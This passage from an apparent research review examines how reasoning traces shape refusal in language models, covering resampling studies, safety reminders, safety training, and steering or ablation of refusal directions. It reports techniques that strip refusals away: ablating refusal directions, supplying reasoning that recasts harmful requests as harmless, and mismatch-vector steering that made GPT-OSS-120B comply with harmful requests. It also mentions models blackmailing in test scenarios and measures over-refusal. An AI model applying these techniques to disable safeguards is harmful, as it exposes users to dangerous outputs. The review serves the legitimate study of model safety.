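Ri and colleagues used a different kind of resampling and concluded that the reasoning mostly continues in the direction its opening has set. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. They made the model answer immediately from each cut-off trace, and from the complete one, eight times. With q for the share of the eight responses that are refusals, their measure is

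continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

If all eight responses agree, the value is 0. If seven are refusals, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44, and if four are refusals, it is 1. A model that refused each time with probability 0.5 would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight responses would often split unevenly.

In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further after that. The responses to most prompts were therefore nearly unanimous by that point. There may still have been exceptions, because the average would also be 0.2 if 23% of the cut-off traces led to evenly split responses and the rest to unanimous ones.

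The measure also doesn't show whether the outcome stays the same. If a model refuses all eight times when its reasoning is cut off at 20% and answers all eight times after the full trace, the continuation variance is 0 at both points, even though the reasoning has reversed the outcome. Some reversals must occur, because the average refusal rates changed with the amount of reasoning. With longer reasoning, most of the models tended to answer both harmful and harmless prompts more often, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

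### Variation between traces and within a trace

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the reasoning matters, but they measure different parts of the same variation. Take one prompt, and let q be the chance of refusal once the beginning of a trace is fixed. Let p be the average of q over all the traces the model might write. Then

4p(1 − p) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q

The left side is the total variation in the outcome when only the prompt is fixed. The first term on the right, which Ri and colleagues report, is the variation within a trace, and the second is the variation between traces. The table gives four invented cases, each with eight traces cut off after 20%.

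| Case | Chance of refusal after each beginning | Total | Within traces | Between traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt settles the outcome | 1 for all eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first fifth settles it | 1 for four, 0 for four | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The first fifth mostly settles it | 0.9 for four, 0.1 for four | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Later text settles it | 0.5 for all eight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two cases both have a continuation variance of 0, but in the second, the outcome still differs from one trace to the next, even though it is fixed once 20% of the trace is written. That outcome can't be predicted from the prompt alone, because the model has not yet sampled any tokens and the activations at the end of the prompt are the same for all eight traces. A perfect probe at that point could learn that the chance of refusal is 50%, but its prediction for a particular trace would be right only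 half the time.

The first-token probe of Ri and colleagues predicted most outcomes well, which suggests that many of their prompts resemble the first case. For the other prompts, low variance between continuations 20% of the way through the trace is compatible with the opening having already decided the outcome. The measurements start at that point, so they can't show how much variation the first fifth removed.

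GPT-OSS-20B appears in both studies, and its results need not conflict. A standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so an average of 0.045 means the scores varied for at least 9% of the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. Suppose 9% of prompts were still equally likely to go either way after the first fifth of the trace and the rest were settled. The average continuation variance would be 0.09 × 0.875, or about 0.08, well below 0.2. So the outcome could form gradually on a selected set of 32 prompts and still look settled early in an average over all prompts.

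The selection of prompts therefore explains much of the difference. The sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts on which the traces disagreed, while the continuation variance is an average over all prompts in a large pool. The pools also differ, since Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts were mostly disguised requests and the other study included many undisguised ones.

The methods differ too. A model that has only restated a borderline request might refuse every time if it has to answer immediately, but its decision might vary a lot if the test regenerates the rest of the trace. Immediate answers can therefore make the later reasoning look less important than it is.

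### Reasoning on and off

For a more direct comparison, Ri and colleagues had each model respond to the same prompts 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and recorded whether the majority of responses were refusals. The majority stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. No model improved on both kinds of prompt. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally became more willing to answer, which reduced mistaken refusals but led to more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B changed in the opposite direction.

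Reasoning changed up to 30% of the majority outcomes, but it mostly made a model more or less cautious overall, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Much larger models also show little overall change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and the non-compliance rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in each. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning affected the wording of refusals more than their number. The share of refusals without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. However, these figures don't show that reasoning left each decision unchanged, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate.

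*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compared five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. It used harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from OR-Bench, and scored each model by

C = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 0.

| Reasoning model / ordinary model | C, reasoning | C, ordinary |
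|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Only DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than its ordinary counterpart. o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, but also 49% of the harmless ones. Most of these pairs differ in much more than reasoning, so the Qwen3 pair, which shares a base model, is the most informative.

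The study also tried to stop seven reasoning models from reasoning by telling them to answer directly. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. C fell from 0.45 to 0.22 in o4-mini but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.54 to 0.52. The instruction itself may have caused the drop in o4-mini, because C also fell by 0.22 in DeepSeek R1 and by 0.31 in GPT-5 Nano, which both kept reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't establish that o4-mini's judgement depends on its reasoning.

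### When the text changes its mind

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. A model may write that a request sounds dangerous, then that the information is harmless, then raise the danger again. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes of stance affect the final decision. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards answering, or neutral.

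Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, the researchers cut the trace off just before it and had the model answer 100 times, then did the same just after it. If the refusal rate is q₁ before a swing towards refusal and q₂ after it, the effect is

Δ = q₂ − q₁

The sign of Δ is reversed for a swing towards answering, so a positive Δ always means the outcome moved in the same direction as the text.

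Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters of all swings occurred when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. When a swing had a significant effect, the outcome moved in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. Such swings were uncommon, averaging between 0.09 and 0.19 per trace.

This suggests that much of the visible wavering has little influence on the decision, and it is better evidence than the continuation variance because it compares the outcome before and after a particular passage. It doesn't rule out small effects. With 100 responses on each side, a change from 50% to 60% refusals would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A swing that has no effect on the outcome can still be part of real deliberation, since someone who considers an objection and rejects it also ends up where they started. A trace can also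 contain reasoning that supports one decision throughout, so counting swings misses some of what we might call deliberation.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* classified 2,844 whole traces instead. In traces where models treated the decision as difficult, they handled 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones correctly. In traces where they assessed the request but treated the decision as straightforward, they handled 61% and 97% correctly. The study describes the second pattern as a warning sign, but we calculate a similar C for both groups, 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 for the first and 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58 for the second. Models therefore separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both groups, and the groups differ mainly in how often the models refused.

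### Reminders to consider safety

If models can deliberate about safety but often don't, a reminder might prompt them to. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, noticed that traces leading to safe responses often contained a question about whether the request was harmful, while traces leading to unsafe ones almost never did. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts such a question into the reasoning. At the end of each line, it measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

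H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the reasoning has settled on a direction, and they insert a reminder when the entropy H falls below 0.5. By default, they do this once per trace.

On HarmBench, Llama Guard 3 classified 45.0% of DeepSeek-R1 7B's responses as safe without SafeRemind and 90.5% with it. But SafeRemind also raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest from 4.4% to 19.2%. Always inserting a reminder into the reasoning, regardless of entropy, raised that rate to 31.6%.

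Ri and colleagues tested their own version of SafeRemind, which could insert up to three reminders. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show what share of the answers to each kind of prompt the reminders removed.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers removed | Harmless answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 7% | 5% |
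| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 54% | 30% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 20% | 8% |

The researchers emphasise that all four models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. But in Olmo and GPT-OSS-20B, the reminders removed a much larger share of the harmful answers than of the harmless ones. In Phi-4-Reasoning, they removed a larger share of the harmless answers, and the model ended up refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

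Even the selective results don't show that the reminders made the models reason more carefully. A model might rate the danger of each request exactly as before but refuse at a lower threshold. It would then refuse more of both the harmless and the harmful requests, and the increase would often be larger for the harmful ones.

The reasoning contained fewer signs of deliberation. With SafeRemind, the number of swings per trace in Olmo fell from 1.43 to 0.30. Across three kinds of reminder and four models, the total number of swings and the number with a significant effect fell in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was GPT-OSS-20B, where SafeRemind raised the number of significant swings from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace. We would expect some of this drop if the reminder settles the decision, because a trace that leans towards refusal from then on is less likely to swing. The change of 38 percentage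 points in Olmo's harmful answers also shows that text in the trace can strongly influence the outcome, even when the model did not write it.

### The case for early reminders

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. They studied six models that reason about images as well as text, and argue that training for better reasoning has made safe behaviour less likely without erasing it. In their method, SafeThink, a separate safety classifier scores each reasoning step. If the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue.

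The share of successful attacks fell from 63.33% to 5.74% for the model LlamaV-o1 on one collection of jailbreaks, and from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision on another. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Without the reminder, even choosing the safest of 20 candidate next steps did not bring the reasoning up to the required safety score. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%.

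The importance of the first few steps fits the other studies, in which the opening of a trace often determined the outcome. The dispute is about side effects. MathVista can't detect over-refusal, because its questions don't resemble dangerous requests. For example, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 7B with SafeRemind refused none of the problems in a mathematics test but refused 19.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. SafeThink may over-refuse less, since it intervenes only when a classifier flags a step as unsafe, but showing this would require a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

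The classifier detects that something is wrong, and the reminder then seems to work by telling the model to be safe rather than by making it reconsider. Ghosal and colleagues found that phrases asking the model to think again without mentioning safety did not bring the reasoning up to the required score, while phrases that explicitly mentioned safety did.

### Safety training

Training can change a model's reasoning more thoroughly than inserting a sentence can. Ri and colleagues applied six training methods to each of four models, and none of the 24 combinations reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. RAPO, which rewards safety reasoning suited to the level of risk, cut harmful answers in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 34.7% but raised these mistaken refusals from 6.0% to 35.0%. STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B,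 lowering mistaken refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

In Qwen3-8B, RAPO widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from 7 to 30 percentage points. This is a gain on measure C, but the model may not be any better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. Before RAPO, it refused so few prompts of either kind that the gap could not have been large. As with the reminders, a lower threshold for refusing could explain at least part of the change.

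The effect on the reasoning depended on where the training examples came from. Training a model on its own traces reduced the number of swings, including those with a significant effect. Training on traces from an external source also reduced the total but mostly preserved the swings with a significant effect. Neither approach consistently added swings.

DeepSeek R1 is the most promising case for training because it was the only reasoning model that clearly outperformed its ordinary counterpart. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compared it with a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate its reasoning traces without reinforcement learning. Both refused 8% of harmless prompts, but R1 refused 85% of harmful ones and the imitator only 65%. The imitator did worse even though it wrote longer traces. The study suggests that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness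 made R1's reasoning useful, and that the imitator learned only the form of that reasoning. R1 is about twenty times as large as the imitator, which could explain some of the gap.

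## Can the first impression, the reasoning and the refusal be separated by intervention?

Resampling shows that the written reasoning can change the outcome, but not how a model combines that reasoning with what it had already encoded about the request. This is hard to determine from the model's own traces because they usually classify the request's harmfulness correctly. An activation halfway through a trace may therefore reflect the request, the text about it, or both.

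An experimenter can separate the reasoning from the first impression by supplying the reasoning. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* combines supplied reasoning with steering in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger counterpart of GPT-OSS-20B.

### Crossing requests with reasoning

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the supplied reasoning can treat it as either, which gives four combinations. In the table, m is the average activation over all four, h is the contribution of the request, d that of the reasoning, and k that of a disagreement between them. The table illustrates the logic and contains no results from the study.

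| | Reasoning treats the request as harmful | Reasoning treats the request as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | m + h + d − k (agree) | m + h − d + k (disagree) |
| Harmless request | m − h + d + k (disagree) | m − h − d − k (agree) |

Adding and subtracting cells isolates each part:

4h = top row − bottom row

4d = left column − right column

4k = disagreeing cells − agreeing cells

Ordinary traces mostly fall into the two agreeing cells. As with harm and refusal, a direction computed from those two cells alone mixes the two components, giving 2(h + d). It does not include k, because k is the same in both cells.

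However, four averages determine four unknowns exactly, so the arithmetic always produces some k. Noise alone would give a "mismatch direction" even in a model that does not represent disagreement. The direction counts as evidence only if it identifies disagreement in new requests, preferably on topics not used to compute it.

The same subtraction can also mislead when applied to refusal rates, because a rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose the log-odds of refusal average 2, and the request and the reasoning each add 2 when they point to harm and subtract 2 when they point to safety. The model then refuses 99.8% of the time when both point to harm, 88% when they disagree, and 12% when both point to safety. The refusal rate averages 88% when they disagree and 56% when they agree, even though disagreement has no effect of its own on the log-odds.

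Reblitz-Richardson tested both kinds of disagreement in GPT-OSS-20B. When he supplied reasoning that treated harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all 7. When he supplied reasoning that treated harmful requests as harmless, it answered 6 of 10 that it normally refused, and 5 of 10 in a replication. If only the request mattered, the model would have refused all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The results are closer to what we would expect if only the reasoning mattered, but the model still refused some harmful requests, which suggests that the request keeps some influence. The samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the refusal rate on the 7 harmless requests goes down to 65%.

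### Three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B

The GPT-OSS-120B study identifies three separable directions in the residual stream: the harmful, mismatch and refusal vectors. Steering along each one had a very different effect.

| Vector | What it encodes, according to the study | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | harmfulness registered before deliberation | smooth changes in behaviour, but loss of ability at high strength |
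| Mismatch | whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together | abrupt compliance in the negative direction, self-doubt and repeated loops of reasoning in the positive one |
| Refusal | refusal, in the standard sense | brittle, with the model collapsing into endless deliberation |

The researchers interpret refusal in this model as an interaction between an intuitive harmfulness signal, the written reasoning, and a coupling mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides the signal. They identify the coupling mechanism with the mismatch vector. Their main evidence is that combining steering along this vector with supplied reasoning made the model comply more often with harmful requests that had resisted either intervention alone, including when the model was tested as an agent.

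### Why the most separable vector worked badly

The refusal vector had the highest linear separability of the three, so it should have been the easiest to read with a probe. We have seen with other properties that directions that are easy to read can have little influence on behaviour, and there is a further reason to expect this in a reasoning model. Once the trace has stated that the model will refuse, the activations contain a clear sign of refusal, but that sign may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Steering along the vector would change the sign but not the text that led to it, and the model would still read that text at every later token.

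A conflict of this kind could also explain the endless deliberation. If the steering pushes the model towards answering while the trace contains reasons to refuse, any conclusion will conflict with one of them, and the model may keep reconsidering. This is a guess, but Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a similar failure in GPT-OSS-20B. When they ablated a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt, 39.9% of the reasoning traces did not finish, compared with 2.4% without the intervention. Some looped and others became gibberish. Ablating a direction taken from the reasoning tokens left only 4.1% unfinished, so the failure depends on the direction or the layer.

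### Does the mismatch vector act as a gate?

The researchers' reading can be written as a small model. Let I be the intuitive signal and D the verdict of the reasoning, each 1 for refusing and −1 for answering. A gate g between 0 and 1 sets how much the reasoning counts:

E = (1 − g)I + gD

The model refuses if E is positive. When I and D agree, g makes no difference. For a harmful request with reasoning that treats it as harmless, E = 1 − 2g. For a harmless request with reasoning that treats it as harmful, E = 2g − 1. Raising g should therefore reduce refusals in the first case and increase them in the second. A vector that only favours answering would reduce refusals in both.

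| Request and reasoning | Steering raises g | Steering favours answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, reasoning agrees | no change | fewer refusals |
| Harmful request, reasoning treats it as harmless | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| Harmless request, reasoning treats it as harmful | more refusals | fewer refusals |
| Harmless request, reasoning agrees | no change | no change |

If negative steering makes the model comply abruptly, that fits a gate only where the reasoning already favoured answering. Where the reasoning favoured refusing, a model that followed it more closely should abruptly refuse. The most informative experiment would steer the model on harmless requests paired with reasoning that treats them as harmful, because the two accounts make opposite predictions in that case.

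If two interventions succeed together but not separately, that is only limited evidence for a gate, because two independent effects and a threshold can produce the same result. Suppose a harmful request starts with a refusal score of 3, the model refuses when the score is above 0, and each intervention subtracts 2. Either intervention alone leaves a score of 1, so the model still refuses. Both together leave −1, so it doesn't.

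The vector may also represent general doubt. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a direction with similar effects in work unrelated to safety. They gave three 32-billion-parameter models questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Each time a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The direction is the difference in mean activation between high and low ratings.

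Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the model would continue with a word such as "Wait" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after the model proposed an answer, high confidence shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, while low confidence lengthened it by up to about 2,500. Accuracy changed little. The quick commitment under high confidence and repeated checking under low confidence look much like the two effects of the mismatch vector.

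A confidence vector would also pass the four-cell test, since a more confident model commits to whatever its reasoning currently favours. Testing each vector on the other's task would reveal more. If the mismatch vector also makes a model stop early or keep checking its answer to a maths problem, it isn't specific to a conflict between harmfulness and reasoning. If the confidence direction changes refusals in the same way, the mismatch vector may be a version of it. Cheng and colleagues have already tried their directions on two tasks, and found that the transfer went only one way. Their confidence direction changed backtracking, but a direction computed from the difference between final and earlier answers changed backtracking with little effect on reported confidence.

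Alternatively, the vector may respond to any text that doesn't belong with the prompt. For example, the question "How do I kill my neighbour's python?" might be followed by reasoning that the user wants to stop a computer program. This reasoning treats a harmful request as harmless, but it is also about the wrong subject, so a direction computed from such pairs could separate them by subject alone. Testing for this requires two sets of examples. In the first, the reasoning should conflict with the prompt about harm but stay on the subject, such as reasoning that the neighbour wants a sick snake put down. In the second, it should agree about harm but change the subject, such as a cake recipe followed by reasoning about a tax return. A vector for harm-related conflict should respond only to the first set.

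Even reasoning on the right subject may be unlike anything the model would write. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another context had almost no effect. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model produced when the researchers resampled its reasoning had larger effects, and more often in the expected direction. Supplied reasoning clearly can change refusals, since Reblitz-Richardson changed them by supplying an argument about the whole request rather than a sentence. But in a crossed design, the model is much less likely to have written the disagreeing traces than the agreeing ones, so a direction that tracks how surprising the text is would separate the cells just as well as one that tracks disagreement.

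Some prompts offer a way around this problem. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes answered and sometimes refused the request for a post against surrogacy, depending on which trace it wrote. For requests like this, an experimenter can use traces the model itself wrote for both verdicts and match them for probability. But these requests are borderline, so a result might not carry over to plainly harmful ones.

Reblitz-Richardson's study also shows why random directions are an essential comparison here. As the case for answering in the supplied reasoning grew stronger, the activations moved along the refusal direction towards answering. But they moved at least as far along about one in five of 500 random directions drawn with the same pattern of variation as real activations. The supplied text had changed the activations in many directions at once, so the movement along the refusal direction was not specific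 to refusal and doesn't establish that the reasoning worked through that direction. The same doubt applies to readings of the mismatch vector after supplied reasoning.

The GPT-OSS-120B results make a coupling mechanism a reasonable hypothesis, but they come from one model with a particular kind of safety training. In models that learned to reason by imitation, the first sentence of the reasoning trace can determine the outcome, and a vector that detects disagreement might have no role.

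### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

Yang and colleagues varied both steering and the reasoning trace in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed the difference in mean activations at the end of the prompt between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests. They used this difference to steer the model away from refusal on 100 other harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. The table shows how often the model complied when its response followed the original trace and when it followed one written under steering.

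| | Original trace | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Response without steering | 0% | 48% |
| Response with steering | 39% | 94% |

Steering and the new trace each had an effect without the other. Their separate effects add up to 87 points, not far from the 94 they produced together, so there is little sign that one controls the other's influence. Such an interaction is hard to detect in percentages near 0 and 100, but two signals whose effects add up would explain the table fairly well.

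Steering produced 70% compliance without the reasoning trace and 39% with the original trace in place. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning partly counteracts the steering. This would also explain why steering can have weak effects in reasoning models, since a change to the activations has to compete with several hundred words that the model has already written.

All four cells use harmful requests, so the experiment can't separate a signal about harm from a signal about refusal, and the direction probably contains both. The percentages are the best over the layers tested, which may inflate the results for some conditions more than others. A trace written under steering may contain part of the harmful answer, in which case the model could copy it into the response without any further decision.

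### Removing a refusal direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether ablation works in reasoning models as it did in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. For each of their four models, they computed two refusal directions by contrasting consistent refusals with consistent answers. One direction uses the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and the other uses the average over all tokens in each reasoning trace.

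The cosine similarity between the two directions was generally low, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. This is weak evidence, because directions from different tokens tend to differ anyway, and an average over a whole trace also reflects its vocabulary. Traces that lead to refusal mention laws and policies more often, so part of the second direction may represent those subjects.

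Ablating either direction reduced refusals in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the distilled Llama model's average score for harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 without the reasoning-token direction and 0.29 without the end-of-prompt direction. In the other three models, ablating the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. Neither position therefore yields a single refusal direction for reasoning models in general. These averages count unfinished traces as zero, so some of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent resistance to ablation comes from traces that never reached a response.

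The Llama result is surprising because Yang and colleagues found that a direction from the end of the prompt had a very strong effect in the same model. One reason for the difference may be that ablation only sets the component along the direction to zero, while steering can push it well past zero. The studies also used different requests to compute their directions and measured compliance differently.

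Ablation also made the models worse at harmless tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the reasoning-token direction and tested the models on a mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems. With two exceptions, scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. For example, a model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%. Ablation had reduced the chat models' performance far less.

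Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal in reasoning models is partly entangled with general ability. The length of the reasoning could also explain the difference. An ablation that causes a serious error at one token in 10,000 would spoil about 0.1% of 10-token answers but 18% of 2,000-token traces. Giving an ablated chat model the same long problems, with instructions to reason step by step, would help separate the two explanations.

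General damage to a model can also reduce refusals by itself. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With a single pass and no refusal direction removed, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its ability to detect harm and 40% of its ability on ordinary tasks, but only 16% of the gap in refusals that it showed at full depth. This adds to the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It also means that a drop in refusals after ablation does not show that the ablated direction was special.

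### One refusal direction or several?

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested whether refusal takes up more than one dimension. He trained a flexible, non-linear classifier f on activations from harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. He then computed

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that increases the classifier's output fastest at the activation x. The main eigenvectors of M are therefore the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive overall. A linear probe gives only one such direction because its gradient is the same everywhere, while a classifier with a curved boundary can give several.

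In the smallest Qwen3 models, removing one direction suppressed most refusals. In Qwen3-8B, harmful answers rose from 0% of test requests to 20% after one direction was removed, 62% after three and 73% after five. In Qwen3-14B, removing even five directions had only a modest effect. Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of these two larger models, which is good evidence that the effect in Qwen3-8B depends on which directions are removed. But in Qwen3-1.7B, removing random directions roughly doubled the share of harmful answers, so part of the effect there comes from general damage to the model.

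Winninger may have needed several directions partly because of how he computed them. He grouped his examples by whether the request was harmful, while Yamaguchi and colleagues grouped theirs by whether the model refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a single direction from Qwen3-8B and cut refusals on their test prompts from 60% to about 8%, so one direction clearly can have a large effect in this model. The size of the gap between the two studies' results means little, because they also used different test prompts and graders.

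Winninger's labels also don't show what the extra dimensions represent. If harm and refusal have separate directions, a classifier for harmful requests can use both, and removing both would work better than removing a mixture of the two. The "refusal subspace" could then consist of one direction for recognising harm, another for refusing, and perhaps some for particular topics. Steering offers some support for this. Adding the first direction made Qwen3-8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and the others had no clear effect. A model may need several directions to produce a refusal even though only one can trigger it.

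Another account describes refusal as a cone. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used optimisation to find whole families of directions that can control refusal. A cone with basis vectors v₁ to vₖ contains every combination

a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, with all the a's at least 0

Any direction inside the cone should control refusal, so different methods can find different directions and all of them can work.

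Low similarity between directions is not enough to establish such a structure. The forum post *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports cosines of around 0.3 between refusal directions for different topics. It sorts about 1,200 harmful prompts into 74 topics, or 16 per topic on average, and averages over so few examples are noisy. Suppose every topic had exactly the same true direction δ. With n harmful and n harmless prompts per topic and a total variance V within each group, two estimates of δ would have a cosine of roughly

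‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2V/n)

If V is 20 times ‖δ‖² and n is 16, this is 0.29. The post also reports that probes trained from different random starting points had different directions, but its author attributes this in the comments mainly to a small, narrow dataset.

Mistaken refusals (over-refusals) may vary more than justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variation in activations. Over-refusals needed substantially more than refusals of harmful requests, and the paper warns that removing only a few directions may miss them. But the count covers everything that varies between the requests, including their subjects, so it isn't a count of the dimensions that control refusal.

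*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but steering along any of them gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses. The paper also uses sparse autoencoders to identify a small core of features that different refusals share, along with many features for particular styles and subjects. These results suggest that an experimenter can have only one effective control over whether the model refuses, even when the refusal subspace has many dimensions.

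Steering along the three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B had clearly different effects, so they did not behave like a single control. The harmful and mismatch vectors may not be refusal directions, or the written reasoning may give a model more ways to reach a refusal. Plotting the same trade-off for all three vectors, with the reasoning first held fixed and then rewritten, would show which explanation is right.
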